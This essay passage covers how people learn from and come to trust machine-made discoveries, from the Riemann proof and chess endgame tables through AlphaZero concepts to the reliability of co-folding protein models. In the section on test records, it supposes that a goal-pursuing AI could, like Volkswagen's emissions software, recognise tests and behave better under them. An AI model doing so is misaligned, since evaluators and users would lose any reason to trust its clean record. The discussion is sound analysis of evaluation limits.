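On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao ranked three new results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* by how well people had digested them. He put a readable proof about the Euler equations for fluids first and the Riemann proof last. He expected people to take some time to digest the Riemann proof, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author questions.

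Tao agrees with De Toffoli and Duede about much of what mathematicians want. An advantage of his account is that a theorem's status doesn't depend on who has understood it so far. If a proof must be intelligible, it is hard to say whether the Riemann hypothesis becomes proved when Alpöge understands the whole argument, when ten specialists do, or when a good student can. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that proof, like understanding, comes in degrees. But a programmer who uses Miller's test needs to know whether the hypothesis is true, and the answer hasn't changed since the kernels accepted the code. It is clearer to say that Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis and that people are still learning why it holds.

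That way of speaking may lead people to stop once a proof has been checked. Tao worries that AI systems will produce proofs faster than anyone can digest them, and that mathematicians will neglect the later stages if they mainly reward whoever finishes first. He also doubts that fluent AI-written explanations will be enough. When a human author struggles with a step, the writing usually shows it, through an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers learn where to slow down. An AI system can polish the easy and difficult steps until they look alike, which makes the text hard to learn from even though it is pleasant to read.

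Mathematicians already seem to have some understanding of the part of the proof that leads from the bound to the zeros. Holtz replaced a continuous range of values with fourth powers and showed that the argument still worked, which would be difficult for someone who had only checked the steps. But neither her paper nor Rubinstein's guide proves the bound itself, so a reader who wants to know why it holds still has to look for the reason in the code.

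## Experiments in teaching people what machines have found

Mathematicians studying the Riemann proof have to extract its ideas from code that wasn't written to teach. Chess players have faced a simpler version of this problem since the 1970s, when programmers began to compute perfect play for positions with only a few pieces.

### Perfect moves without reasons

An *endgame table* gives the best move in every position with a small number of pieces. A program builds one by working backwards from every possible checkmate. It first finds the positions from which a player can deliver checkmate in one move, then the positions in which the opponent can't avoid moving into one of those, and it continues until no new wins or losses turn up. The remaining positions are draws. Tables now cover all of the more than 400 trillion positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

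The longest chess win with seven pieces left on the board takes 549 moves against the best defence. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé, who played through a 262-move win with six pieces, said that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

People can learn something from the shorter endings. In the late 1970s, the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook within 50 moves. Textbooks called this ending a routine win, and perfect play would have needed only 31 moves from his starting position. But he was playing against a program by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, which used a complete table of the ending to defend in ways the textbooks didn't cover, and he failed. After a few weeks of study, Browne tried another 31-move position and captured the rook on his fiftieth move, which won the bet but took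 19 moves more than necessary.

A short program can generate any of these tables from the rules of chess, but a player can't run that program in her head. She needs advice about things she can see and remember, such as keeping the rook close to the king. Nobody has found such advice for the longest wins, and it may not exist.

### The human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, explained the difficulty using the idea of a *human window*, the range of methods that people can use. A computer can play a chess ending by looking up stored answers, which takes an enormous memory and hardly any calculation, or by searching ahead from the rules, which takes little memory and an enormous amount of calculation. People can do neither, because they remember only a moderate number of patterns and reason only a few steps from each, so they need a method between these extremes.

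A method written as explicit rules can still be too complex for people to understand easily. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) recount in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that early programs learned decision trees, which are branching series of questions, for chess endings. The questions were about features of the board that people had chosen carefully, but the trees were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them.

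In 1983, Michie and the chess player and computer scientist Danny Kopec wrote a report for the European Commission called *Mismatch between Machine Representations and Human Concepts*. They were more concerned with industry than with chess, and their cases included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and a Dutch steel mill where operators struggled to follow an automated control system. An operator who can't follow a system can't tell whether an odd reading calls for action, so he may fail to step in when he should. Kopec and Michie wanted engineers to build systems around concepts that people can use, even if that made the systems somewhat less efficient.

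Three Mile Island is an imperfect example of their argument. An indicator light helped mislead the operators by showing that a valve had received the signal to close, when the valve was actually stuck open. A better light would have helped them without any change in the plant's underlying concepts. The steel mill is closer to what Michie had in mind.

### A test for explanations

In 1988 Michie turned the idea into a set of criteria, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) set out in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A *weak* learner predicts better as it receives more data. A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. An *ultra-strong* learner must also teach its result to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the data alone. The network that predicted planetary orbits was a weak learner. The old programs that produced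 decision trees for chess endings were strong learners, but experts learned little from them.

Ai and colleagues write the effect of an explanation as a difference:

*E* = *C*ₑₓ − *C*

*C*ₑₓ is the average accuracy on new cases of people who studied the explanation, and *C* is the average accuracy of similar people who studied only the examples. *E* is positive if the explanation helped and negative if it did harm. The measure does not depend on how clear the explanation seemed, which is an advantage because people often overrate their own understanding.

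*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that AI systems that do science should aim to be ultra-strong learners, and adds that different scientists may need different explanations. The result of a test therefore depends on who takes it, since an explanation that works for number theorists could fail for everyone else.

### Grandparents in disguise

Muggleton and colleagues were the first to apply the ultra-strong criterion in an experiment. They used *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules people can read. One such rule is that X stands in relation *p* to Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y, which means that *p* is the grandparent relation.

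They first studied what makes rules like this easy to follow. Seventy-eight cognitive science students, all with some training in logic and programming, saw a family tree and the rules for four unnamed relations. For each relation, they answered seven questions, such as whether it held between two particular people, and tried to name it. The table shows the average number of correct answers.

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Students who named it wrongly |
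|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Grandparent | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Great-grandparent | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Ancestor | 5.8 | 3.1 |

Finding the name may have helped the students answer, or the more able students may have done better at both tasks. In a pilot study, some students wrote down names for the relations before answering, without being asked, so they at least seem to have found names useful.

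The rules for "ancestor" are short, but the students found them the hardest. An ancestor of Y is either a parent of Y or a parent of one of Y's ancestors, so the definition refers to itself. The researchers could cut the rules for "great-grandparent" from eight to three by defining "parent" first, but they found only weak evidence that this improved the scores.

In the second experiment, the researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a fact about invented chemicals. People couldn't work out the rule from examples alone, but when they received the rule that a program had learned from the examples, they could apply it correctly to new cases. This met Michie's criterion, and it shows that a rule can be hard to discover but easy to use once someone states it. However, all the participants already knew what a grandparent was, so the experiment doesn't show that people can learn a concept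 that is new to them.

### When an explanation does harm

Ai and colleagues tested whether explanations could also make people worse at a task. They first tested Imperial College undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers on noughts and crosses, and found no consistent effect. Most of the adults were probably too good at the game already, while the children seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information.

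So the researchers disguised noughts and crosses as the *Island Game*, in which two players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands. Each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. Every winning set corresponds to a line in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

Participants first chose moves in 15 positions, five of which they could win in one move, five in two and five in three. They then practised on nine more positions and learned which moves were right. Half also received written and visual explanations derived from rules that a program had learned. Finally, everyone chose moves in rotated and reflected versions of the first 15 positions. The main analysis covered 58 online participants whose first scores were close to average, with 29 in each group.

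| Positions | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | No clear difference |
| Win in two moves | The group with explanations did better (*p* = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | The group with explanations got worse after training (*p* = 0.005) |

A *p* of 0.028 means a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the explanations had no effect. The rule for winning in two moves is short. The player should create two threats at once, only one of which the opponent can block, and leave the opponent with no threats. The rule for winning in three moves has seven parts when written in full, and describes a threat, the opponent's reply and then the two-move rule.

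Ai and colleagues explain these results with a *cognitive window* defined by two conditions. People must be able to take in the whole rule, or they will remember only fragments and play worse than if they had used their own judgement. Using the rule must also take less effort than solving the problem without it. The rule for winning in one move fails the second condition, because anyone can see a winning move without being taught the rule.

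The researchers estimated the first limit from what participants wrote about their own moves. The online group rarely described more than two parts of the three-move rule, and nobody in any group explained a three-move win well. Because the limit came from the same people whose scores it was meant to explain, it needs testing on others. A separate trial with students had only nine in the analysis, too few to confirm the effect. The harm is still a useful finding, because it means that giving people a correct explanation isn't always safe.

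In these studies, a person had to adapt the explanations by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that step with language models in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. The task was to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A test that splits eight possibly faulty parts into two groups of four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one part from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits on average. So a good strategy is to split the possibilities as evenly as the circuit allows.

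The analysis covered 144 people. Forty learned from examples alone, 62 also had explanations written by language models, and 42 had brief ones written by an expert. The three groups did about equally well on circuits and on two related problems. Among the 56 people who had started well, those with the expert's explanations did better on circuits than those with no explanations. The models' explanations made no difference in this group.

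Three language models had rated the automated explanations higher than the handwritten ones from earlier studies. They gave higher ratings for depth and detail, and did not penalise explanations for being more complicated than the task required. The models in this study are now far behind the best available, so the result is little evidence of how well current systems can teach. It is still a good reason to measure what people learn instead of having another model rate the explanations.

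### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

None of these experiments taught people anything new to humanity. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to do that in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became much stronger than any person. Researchers found that its network had developed many human chess concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*), but Schut and colleagues wanted the concepts that people didn't already have.

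They started from pairs of plans, one that AlphaZero preferred and one that it had considered and rejected. Its network represents each position in a plan as a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers defined a concept as a matching list of weights, *v*. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, written *v* · *z*, for how strongly the concept is present. They searched for weights that satisfied

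*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

at every step *t*, where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred plan and *z*⁻ from the rejected one. This means that the preferred plan always shows at least as much of the concept. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They also favoured lists in which most of the weights were zero, to keep each concept simple.

Many of the results were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and checked that it learned more than it did from random positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

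To test for novelty, the researchers compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. In one late layer of the network, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human ones in 7,857. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both.

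They then recruited four of the world's best players. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. The players then studied AlphaZero's answers and the continuations it had calculated, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

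| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the positions, a grandmaster made the natural move, bringing a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, where it provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakened the opponent's king, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four positions for this concept before studying AlphaZero's answers, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

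All four players improved, but the evidence is thin. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept is one independent observation. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but the observations aren't independent, because they come from only four people.

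There was also no control group, so the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than the concepts they were taught. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who search for unusual ideas all the time. A further study could test this by having some grandmasters practise on equally surprising positions that illustrate other concepts. If they improved just as much, the gain would have little to do with the particular concepts.

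The filters also limit the conclusions. The researchers deliberately chose concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples, so the results don't show what proportion of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The high rejection rate doesn't mean that people could never learn the rest, since many of the rejected concepts may have been familiar or useless. The novelty filter shows only that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. People may already have thought of it, and the grandmasters found a quarter of the moves before any teaching. The experiment is evidence that the best human experts can learn some of what a superhuman program has discovered.

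If the players did learn the concepts, they learned them by studying examples, as they had learned most other chess patterns. They gained some ability to foresee good moves in new positions, which is part of a working grasp. It is less clear whether anyone could say what they had learned. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the examples of a concept have in common, and that their own descriptions may not fully capture it.

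### Detectors that physicists had to decipher

Physicists have tried to learn from machine discoveries without a set of puzzles to guide them. A gravitational-wave detector splits a laser beam, sends the two halves along arms several kilometres long and recombines them. A passing wave changes the arms' lengths by much less than the width of a proton, and the recombined light reveals the change. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a computer to search for better detector layouts.

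Their program started from a large grid of possible mirrors, lasers and other parts, and repeatedly adjusted their properties to reduce the noise in a simulated detector. A mirror that reflects no light is effectively absent, so the program could change the layout by adjusting how reflective each mirror was. The best designs would outperform a planned next-generation detector, and for some kinds of signal would increase the volume of space in which it could detect sources by up to 50 times. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, they could detect those sources up to about 3.7 times as far away. These gains come from simulations, and nobody has built the detectors.

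The physicists published 50 of the designs in a "Detector Zoo". They worked out the physical ideas behind some and left others for colleagues to study. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that his team needed months to understand an earlier design from this line of work, which added a three-kilometre ring where light circulated before reaching the sensor. They concluded that the ring probably reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had described decades before but nobody had tried in an experiment. The design would have made the existing LIGO detectors 10% to 15% more sensitive.

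In this case the explanation was already in the literature, and the physicists had to recognise it, much as researchers recognised Fourier structure in the modular-arithmetic network. Other designs in the collection may not have a published explanation. But the physicists have an advantage over the grandmasters, because they already know the equations that govern every mirror and laser. They can remove a part in the simulation, see what gets worse and form an idea of what the part was for. Without such an idea, they can still calculate how well a design would perform, but they can't easily use its trick in a different instrument, the way they could with the ring.

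### Inventing words for machine concepts

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that if machines make discoveries, someone will have to express them in a vocabulary that scientists can recognise and understand. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like old ones, and that a truly novel concept may need a new term.

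John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim developed this proposal in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and that they need new words, or *neologisms*, to communicate. People could use some of these words to teach a model a human concept precisely, and others to refer to a concept that the model has and people lack. A good word has to be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative.

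They showed how to add such a word to a language model. A model stores each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. The researchers added one new list and trained only those numbers on examples of the behaviour they wanted. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Kim and colleagues trained new words for other behaviours, including flattery and giving wrong answers, and asked the models what the words meant. To check a definition, they put it in a prompt in place of the word and measured whether it produced the same behaviour. Some definitions passed even though they made little sense to people. For example, the ordinary word "lack" made a model's answers shorter, though no English speaker would use it to ask for a short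 answer.

These experiments show that a new word can give people a way to control a model, but not that people understand the concept behind it. Someone can type a word that reliably produces short answers while knowing only that it has this effect, just as Putnam could talk correctly about elms without being able to recognise one. Putnam could ask someone who can tell elms from beeches, but if only the model can apply a word to new cases, its users have no human expert to ask. They may also disagree about the word's meaning without realising it, as people do even with "penguin".

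Hewitt and colleagues could reply that people often use a word before they understand it well. A student hears "resonance" long before she can predict which bridges will shake, and the word helps her connect examples. A name for one of AlphaZero's concepts might help players collect examples, argue about doubtful cases and notice when they mean different things by it. The students who named Muggleton's relations correctly did better, but they already knew the names and understood the relations.

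Researchers could test this directly by applying Michie's criterion. They would give two groups of players the same positions to study, teach one group a new word for what the positions have in common, and compare how well both groups find the right moves in new positions.

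## Trusting a model by its record

Most people who rely on a machine-discovered model will never learn the ideas behind it, and for many models nobody yet knows what they are. The Riemann proof came with a check that settled whether it was right, but a network that predicts the weather or the shape of a protein has no proof, so its users have to judge it by other evidence, mainly how accurate its predictions have been so far.

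### Reliable processes

In the 1970s the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. This view, called *reliabilism*, explains why people can trust their memory of breakfast without knowing how memory works. Goldman later compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If a good cup comes from a good machine, and not by luck from a bad one, the next cup is likely to be good too.

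Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to the opacity that Humphreys found in simulations. On their account, *computational reliabilism*, scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's result without following its steps, provided that the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence that it does:

- Engineers check that the program solves its equations correctly, and compare its results with measurements (*validation*).
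- Researchers see whether models built in different ways give the same result (*robustness analysis*).
- The techniques have a history of success and failure.
- Experts judge the assumptions and notice implausible results.

Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other represented local populations and the travel between them. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted 5% to 10% more infections because it assumed that people in each area mix evenly. The agreement suggests that the timing doesn't depend on how a model represents contacts. But both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so they would have agreed even if those conditions had been wrong.

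Goldman didn't require people to know that their process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want scientists to have reasons for trusting their checks. Those reasons may need checking too, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends. In practice it tends to end at something people can observe directly, such as whether it rained.

Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the account to machine learning and sorts the evidence into technical performance, links to established science, and scrutiny by a wider community. To show why good performance isn't enough, Durán gives the example of a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photos. The network scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC, meaning that, given one photo from each group, it would rate the criminal's face as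 the more criminal about 95% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found a real difference between the two sets of photos.

Durán argues that this gave nobody a reason to believe that a particular man was a criminal. Crime depends on laws, circumstances and convictions, and no accepted theory connects it to the curve of a person's mouth. His demand for a theory may be too strong as a general rule, since surgeons relied on ether for decades without knowing how it made patients unconscious. But the surgeons could see that ether worked, whereas the face network was tested only on more photos from the same collection. It might have sorted them by lighting, expression or the kind of person the police arrest.

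Any claim of reliability must also specify the range of cases it covers. A kitchen thermometer may be accurate up to 200 degrees and useless in a furnace. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman asks over what range of cases people should measure an algorithm's reliability, since the choice can determine whether the algorithm counts as reliable.

### Trusting an expert

People already depend on reasoning they can't follow when they consult a doctor. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), Hardwig argued that a patient can have good reason to believe a diagnosis if she has good reason to think her doctor has good reasons for it, even if she doesn't understand those reasons. He thought it could even be irrational for her to insist on thinking for herself, because her own judgment would probably be worse.

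This supports trust in opaque models less than it seems to, because the patient ultimately relies on someone who knows the reasons, and another doctor can examine those reasons and object. With an opaque model, the patient trusts the doctor, the doctor trusts the software company, and the company's engineers trust their test results, but none of them knows why the model gave this diagnosis.

Hardwig also pointed out that laypeople can question an expert's competence, honesty and interests even when they can't assess her argument. They can ask similar questions about a model, such as who trained it, on which patients, and who profits if it recommends treatment. But an expert can also tell them when a case is unlike any she has seen. Some models produce a confidence score, which helps only if it is reliable.

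### Whether opacity is the real obstacle

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that when a model fails to help us understand something, the cause is usually *link uncertainty* and not the opacity that people blame. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent. One of her examples is a network that classified photos of skin as well as dermatologists did. Its workings were opaque, but doctors have plenty of independent evidence that the look of a mole is related to cancer. She contrasts it with a network that guessed people's sexual orientation from their faces, where the link between the two was speculative. The criminal-face network has the same weakness, and publishing all its parameters would not supply the missing evidence.

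Sullivan does think people need a rough idea of what a model responds to. This matters because evidence that a link exists doesn't show that the model uses it. Members of the team behind the skin network later noticed that their algorithm seemed more likely to call a mole cancerous if the photo included a ruler. Doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. The evidence for a link between moles and cancer was as strong as before, but the algorithm was relying partly on the ruler.

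Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in 2022 that Sullivan's claim depends on what we mean by understanding. An opaque network can help people understand in a weak sense, for example by showing that two things are related. To explain why, people need to know how the network gets from one to the other. This seems right, and the same holds for trust. Better evidence about skin cancer would give a doctor more reason to think that some network could succeed, but she would still have to find out whether this one succeeds for the right reasons.

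### Suggesting a conclusion and justifying it

Scientists can often avoid the problem by using a model only to suggest ideas, which they then justify by other means. Eamon Duede makes this point in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), using an old distinction between coming up with an idea and showing that it is true. In one of his cases, a network learned to predict one property of mathematical knots from several others. The researchers worked out which inputs mattered most, and mathematicians used them to guess a formula. They found counterexamples to the first guess, corrected it, and proved the new version. The theorem depends only on the proof, so flaws in the network would not undermine it.

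Durán describes a similar case in medicine. A program from the company BenevolentAI searched a network of facts about genes, diseases and drugs, and suggested that the arthritis drug baricitinib might help people with Covid-19. Durán asks what justified the researchers in believing this. On Duede's view, they only needed enough confidence to run a trial. The British RECOVERY trial later tested baricitinib on about 8,000 patients in hospital. Within 28 days, 12% of those who received it had died, compared with 14% of the others. A doctor who prescribes the drug today relies on trials like this one and doesn't need to consider the program.

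The distinction between suggestions and conclusions works best when someone can check each suggestion. Google DeepMind's database of protein structures contains more than 200 million predictions, and laboratories will never test most of them. A biologist who plans an experiment around one of these predictions is treating it as a conclusion, whatever its makers intended. An opaque model that only makes suggestions can also mislead people by what it leaves out, since nobody runs a trial of a drug that the program ranked last. When we have no separate way to check a model's output, we have to judge it by the model's record.

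### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose that a model has passed *n* tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. So 3,000 tests without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the model fails less than 0.1% of the time. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would still pass all 3,000 tests about one time in 20.

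A model with a failure rate of up to 0.1% could fail up to 1,000 times a year if people use it a million times. To support a rate below one in a million, testers would need three million tests without a failure. They also have to count every model they tried. If a company tests 20 models that each fail once in 1,000 cases and releases one with a perfect score, there is a 64% chance that at least one will qualify by luck.

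The calculation assumes several things that people often forget to check:

- The tests are independent of one another.
- The test cases are a random sample of the cases in which people will use the model.
- The model behaves the same way in tests as in use.
- Somebody can recognise a failure.

If we use the result to decide whether a model is safe enough, we also assume that no single failure is bad enough to outweigh the successes.

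Tests can easily be less independent than they seem. If a face-recognition system makes no errors on 3,000 photos of the same 30 people, that record may be little better evidence than passing 30 independent tests, which would support only the claim that its failure rate is below 10%.

*Distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model was tested on and those people use it for, breaks the assumption about sampling. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of face recognition during the pandemic, when people began to wear masks. The software hadn't changed, but its old record was no longer a good guide. Durán suggests suspending trust in such a system until the old conditions return or somebody adapts it. IBM's Watson for Oncology had a related problem. According to Durán, it did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark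 only a fraction of its results matched the local doctors' best judgement. This disagreement doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, but it does show that success in one country didn't establish its reliability in another.

Rare disasters show why the assumption about the harm done by failures matters. A model that fails once in 10,000 cases will pass 3,000 tests in a row about 74% of the time, but its high average success rate is little reason to trust it if the one failure destroys a power station. Humphreys used this point against reliabilism in a 2020 lecture, arguing that one egregious error, such as identifying the wrong person as a murderer, can be a reason to stop regarding a system as reliable even though its success rate has hardly changed.

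Durán answers that it depends on why the error happened. If the error disappears when people run the program again under the same conditions, it may have been bad luck. If it comes back, something is wrong with the program or the evidence for it, and they should look for the cause. This is sensible advice for engineers, but it doesn't fully answer Humphreys. Someone deciding whether to use the system also needs to know how much harm a failure would do, and a random failure can do as much harm as a systematic one.

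Durán's own example of a rare, serious error is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, which ended about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software tried to store a horizontal velocity value that was too large for the format, which could hold no number above 32,767. The software had worked on the slower Ariane 4. The failure looks more like distribution shift than bad luck, since any Ariane 5 on the same path would have had the same problem. Another hundred successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, but an engineer who knew about the limit could have predicted it with a little arithmetic.

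A record can also mislead if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would only have produced more clean results. The fraud was discovered after researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software didn't recognise a test. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI system that pursues goals might learn to do something similar.

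### Where will the drug bind?

Models that predict protein structure have one of the best records of any opaque models. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in that shape. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 and similar *co-folding* models predict the protein's shape together with the position of a smaller molecule (a *ligand*). In a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their true position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

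These models also estimate their own accuracy. The most familiar score, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 and predicts how well the distances between nearby atoms will match those in a structure measured by experiment. People generally treat a score above 70 as good and above 90 as very good. The model learns to produce this score from past cases, as it learns everything else, and doesn't calculate the forces on the ligand. A high score doesn't mean the ligand would bind.

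*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested four of these models on cases where chemistry gives a fairly clear answer. One was the protein CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The researchers replaced the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP and asked the models for new predictions. They also ran physical simulations to see whether the ATP would stay bound.

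| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | Where the models put the ATP | Time bound in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to its true position | 61% |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | Still in the pocket, in all four models | 42% |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky | Still fully in the pocket in two models, and near it in the others | 0% |
| Amino acids with very different properties | Still in the pocket | 0% |

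Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The glycine result is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because the simulated ATP also stayed in the pocket much of the time. The model failed more clearly on the other two replacements.

Masters and colleagues then made the same kinds of changes to 285 protein-ligand complexes and gave them to AlphaFold 3. It left the ligand in place in more than half of the cases it originally got right. Its confidence scores were little help in identifying these cases. Among complexes with a score above 80, it put the ligand in the original position 78% of the time before the changes and 42% to 52% of the time after them.

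The models did respond to some changes in the ligand. When the researchers attached small chemical groups to a sugar to weaken its hold on another protein, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of the pocket, while the model Chai-1 moved it out after the first group. Masters and colleagues say Chai-1 responded as expected. But in their simulations the sugar stayed bound 81% of the time with one group attached and 6% with two, so Chai-1 may have moved it too soon.

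They also suggest why the models missed the changes to the pocket. Before making a prediction, most co-folding models look up related proteins and known structures. A protein with a few altered amino acids has the same relatives as before, so the model receives nearly the same information and gives nearly the same answer.

This complicates Sullivan's argument. Chemists have excellent evidence that the shape and charge of a pocket determine what binds there. But the models could reach the right answer for natural proteins without using that link properly, and their accuracy on those proteins didn't show whether they were using it properly.

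### What newer models do

Changes to a single amino acid are much more common in practice than the replacement of an entire pocket, and they can make a tumour or a virus resistant to a drug. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 both have limited accuracy in predicting how such changes deform a protein, especially when the effect is large.

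The models also do worse on unfamiliar complexes. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,600 complexes released after the models' training data ended. Their paper, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, concludes that four leading models largely memorise ligand positions. Walters reports in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* that accuracy falls almost linearly as complexes become less similar to the training data.

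Other results are more encouraging. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that researchers found about as many new ligands, of similar quality, using protein structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, as they did using structures measured by experiment. Clinical Laboratory International, a trade magazine, reports that Isomorphic Labs' system IsoDDE doubled accuracy on novel targets in February 2026. In June, Genesis Molecular AI (2026) reported that its Pearl system placed 89% of ligands within 2 ångströms in another test, when given three amino acids in the pocket as a guide. IsoDDE and Pearl are large improvements, but we can't infer from a system's accuracy on new natural complexes how it would respond to an altered pocket.

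According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), the Boltz models can apply simple physical rules while they build a structure, such as keeping atoms apart. That should prevent impossible overlaps, but a ligand can still sit in a pocket with nothing to hold it there. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) explored the full range of structures that Boltz-2 can produce, including very rare ones. For chignolin, a tiny protein that is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, the model gave a 0.0025% chance of leaving the folded state. It was better at placing two drugs on another protein. It placed the first drug in one pocket when that drug was alone, and in a different pocket when Hasyim added the second, as in the experimental structures. But those structures were in its training data, so it may have memorised them. Hasyim concludes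 that Boltz-2 has learned some physics and also memorised a good deal.

The confidence scores have not solved the problem either. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, took 25 predictions per complex from each of seven models. The prediction with the highest confidence was correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for one chosen at random. The difference was small partly because the 25 predictions were usually all right or all wrong. Confidence was more useful for distinguishing complexes the models predicted well from those they predicted badly, with an average AUC of 0.757.

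Broster and colleagues got better results by measuring how closely the predictions agree. For each prediction, they took the distances *δ* to the three most similar ones, counted any distance above 2 ångströms as 2, and calculated

*S* = 1 − average of (*δ*/2)

*S* is at least 0.9 if every prediction has three others within 0.2 ångströms, and 0 if none has another within 2 ångströms. This score reached an AUC of 0.866. In the tenth of cases with the highest agreement, 96.1% of the chosen predictions were correct, compared with 5.8% in the tenth with the lowest.

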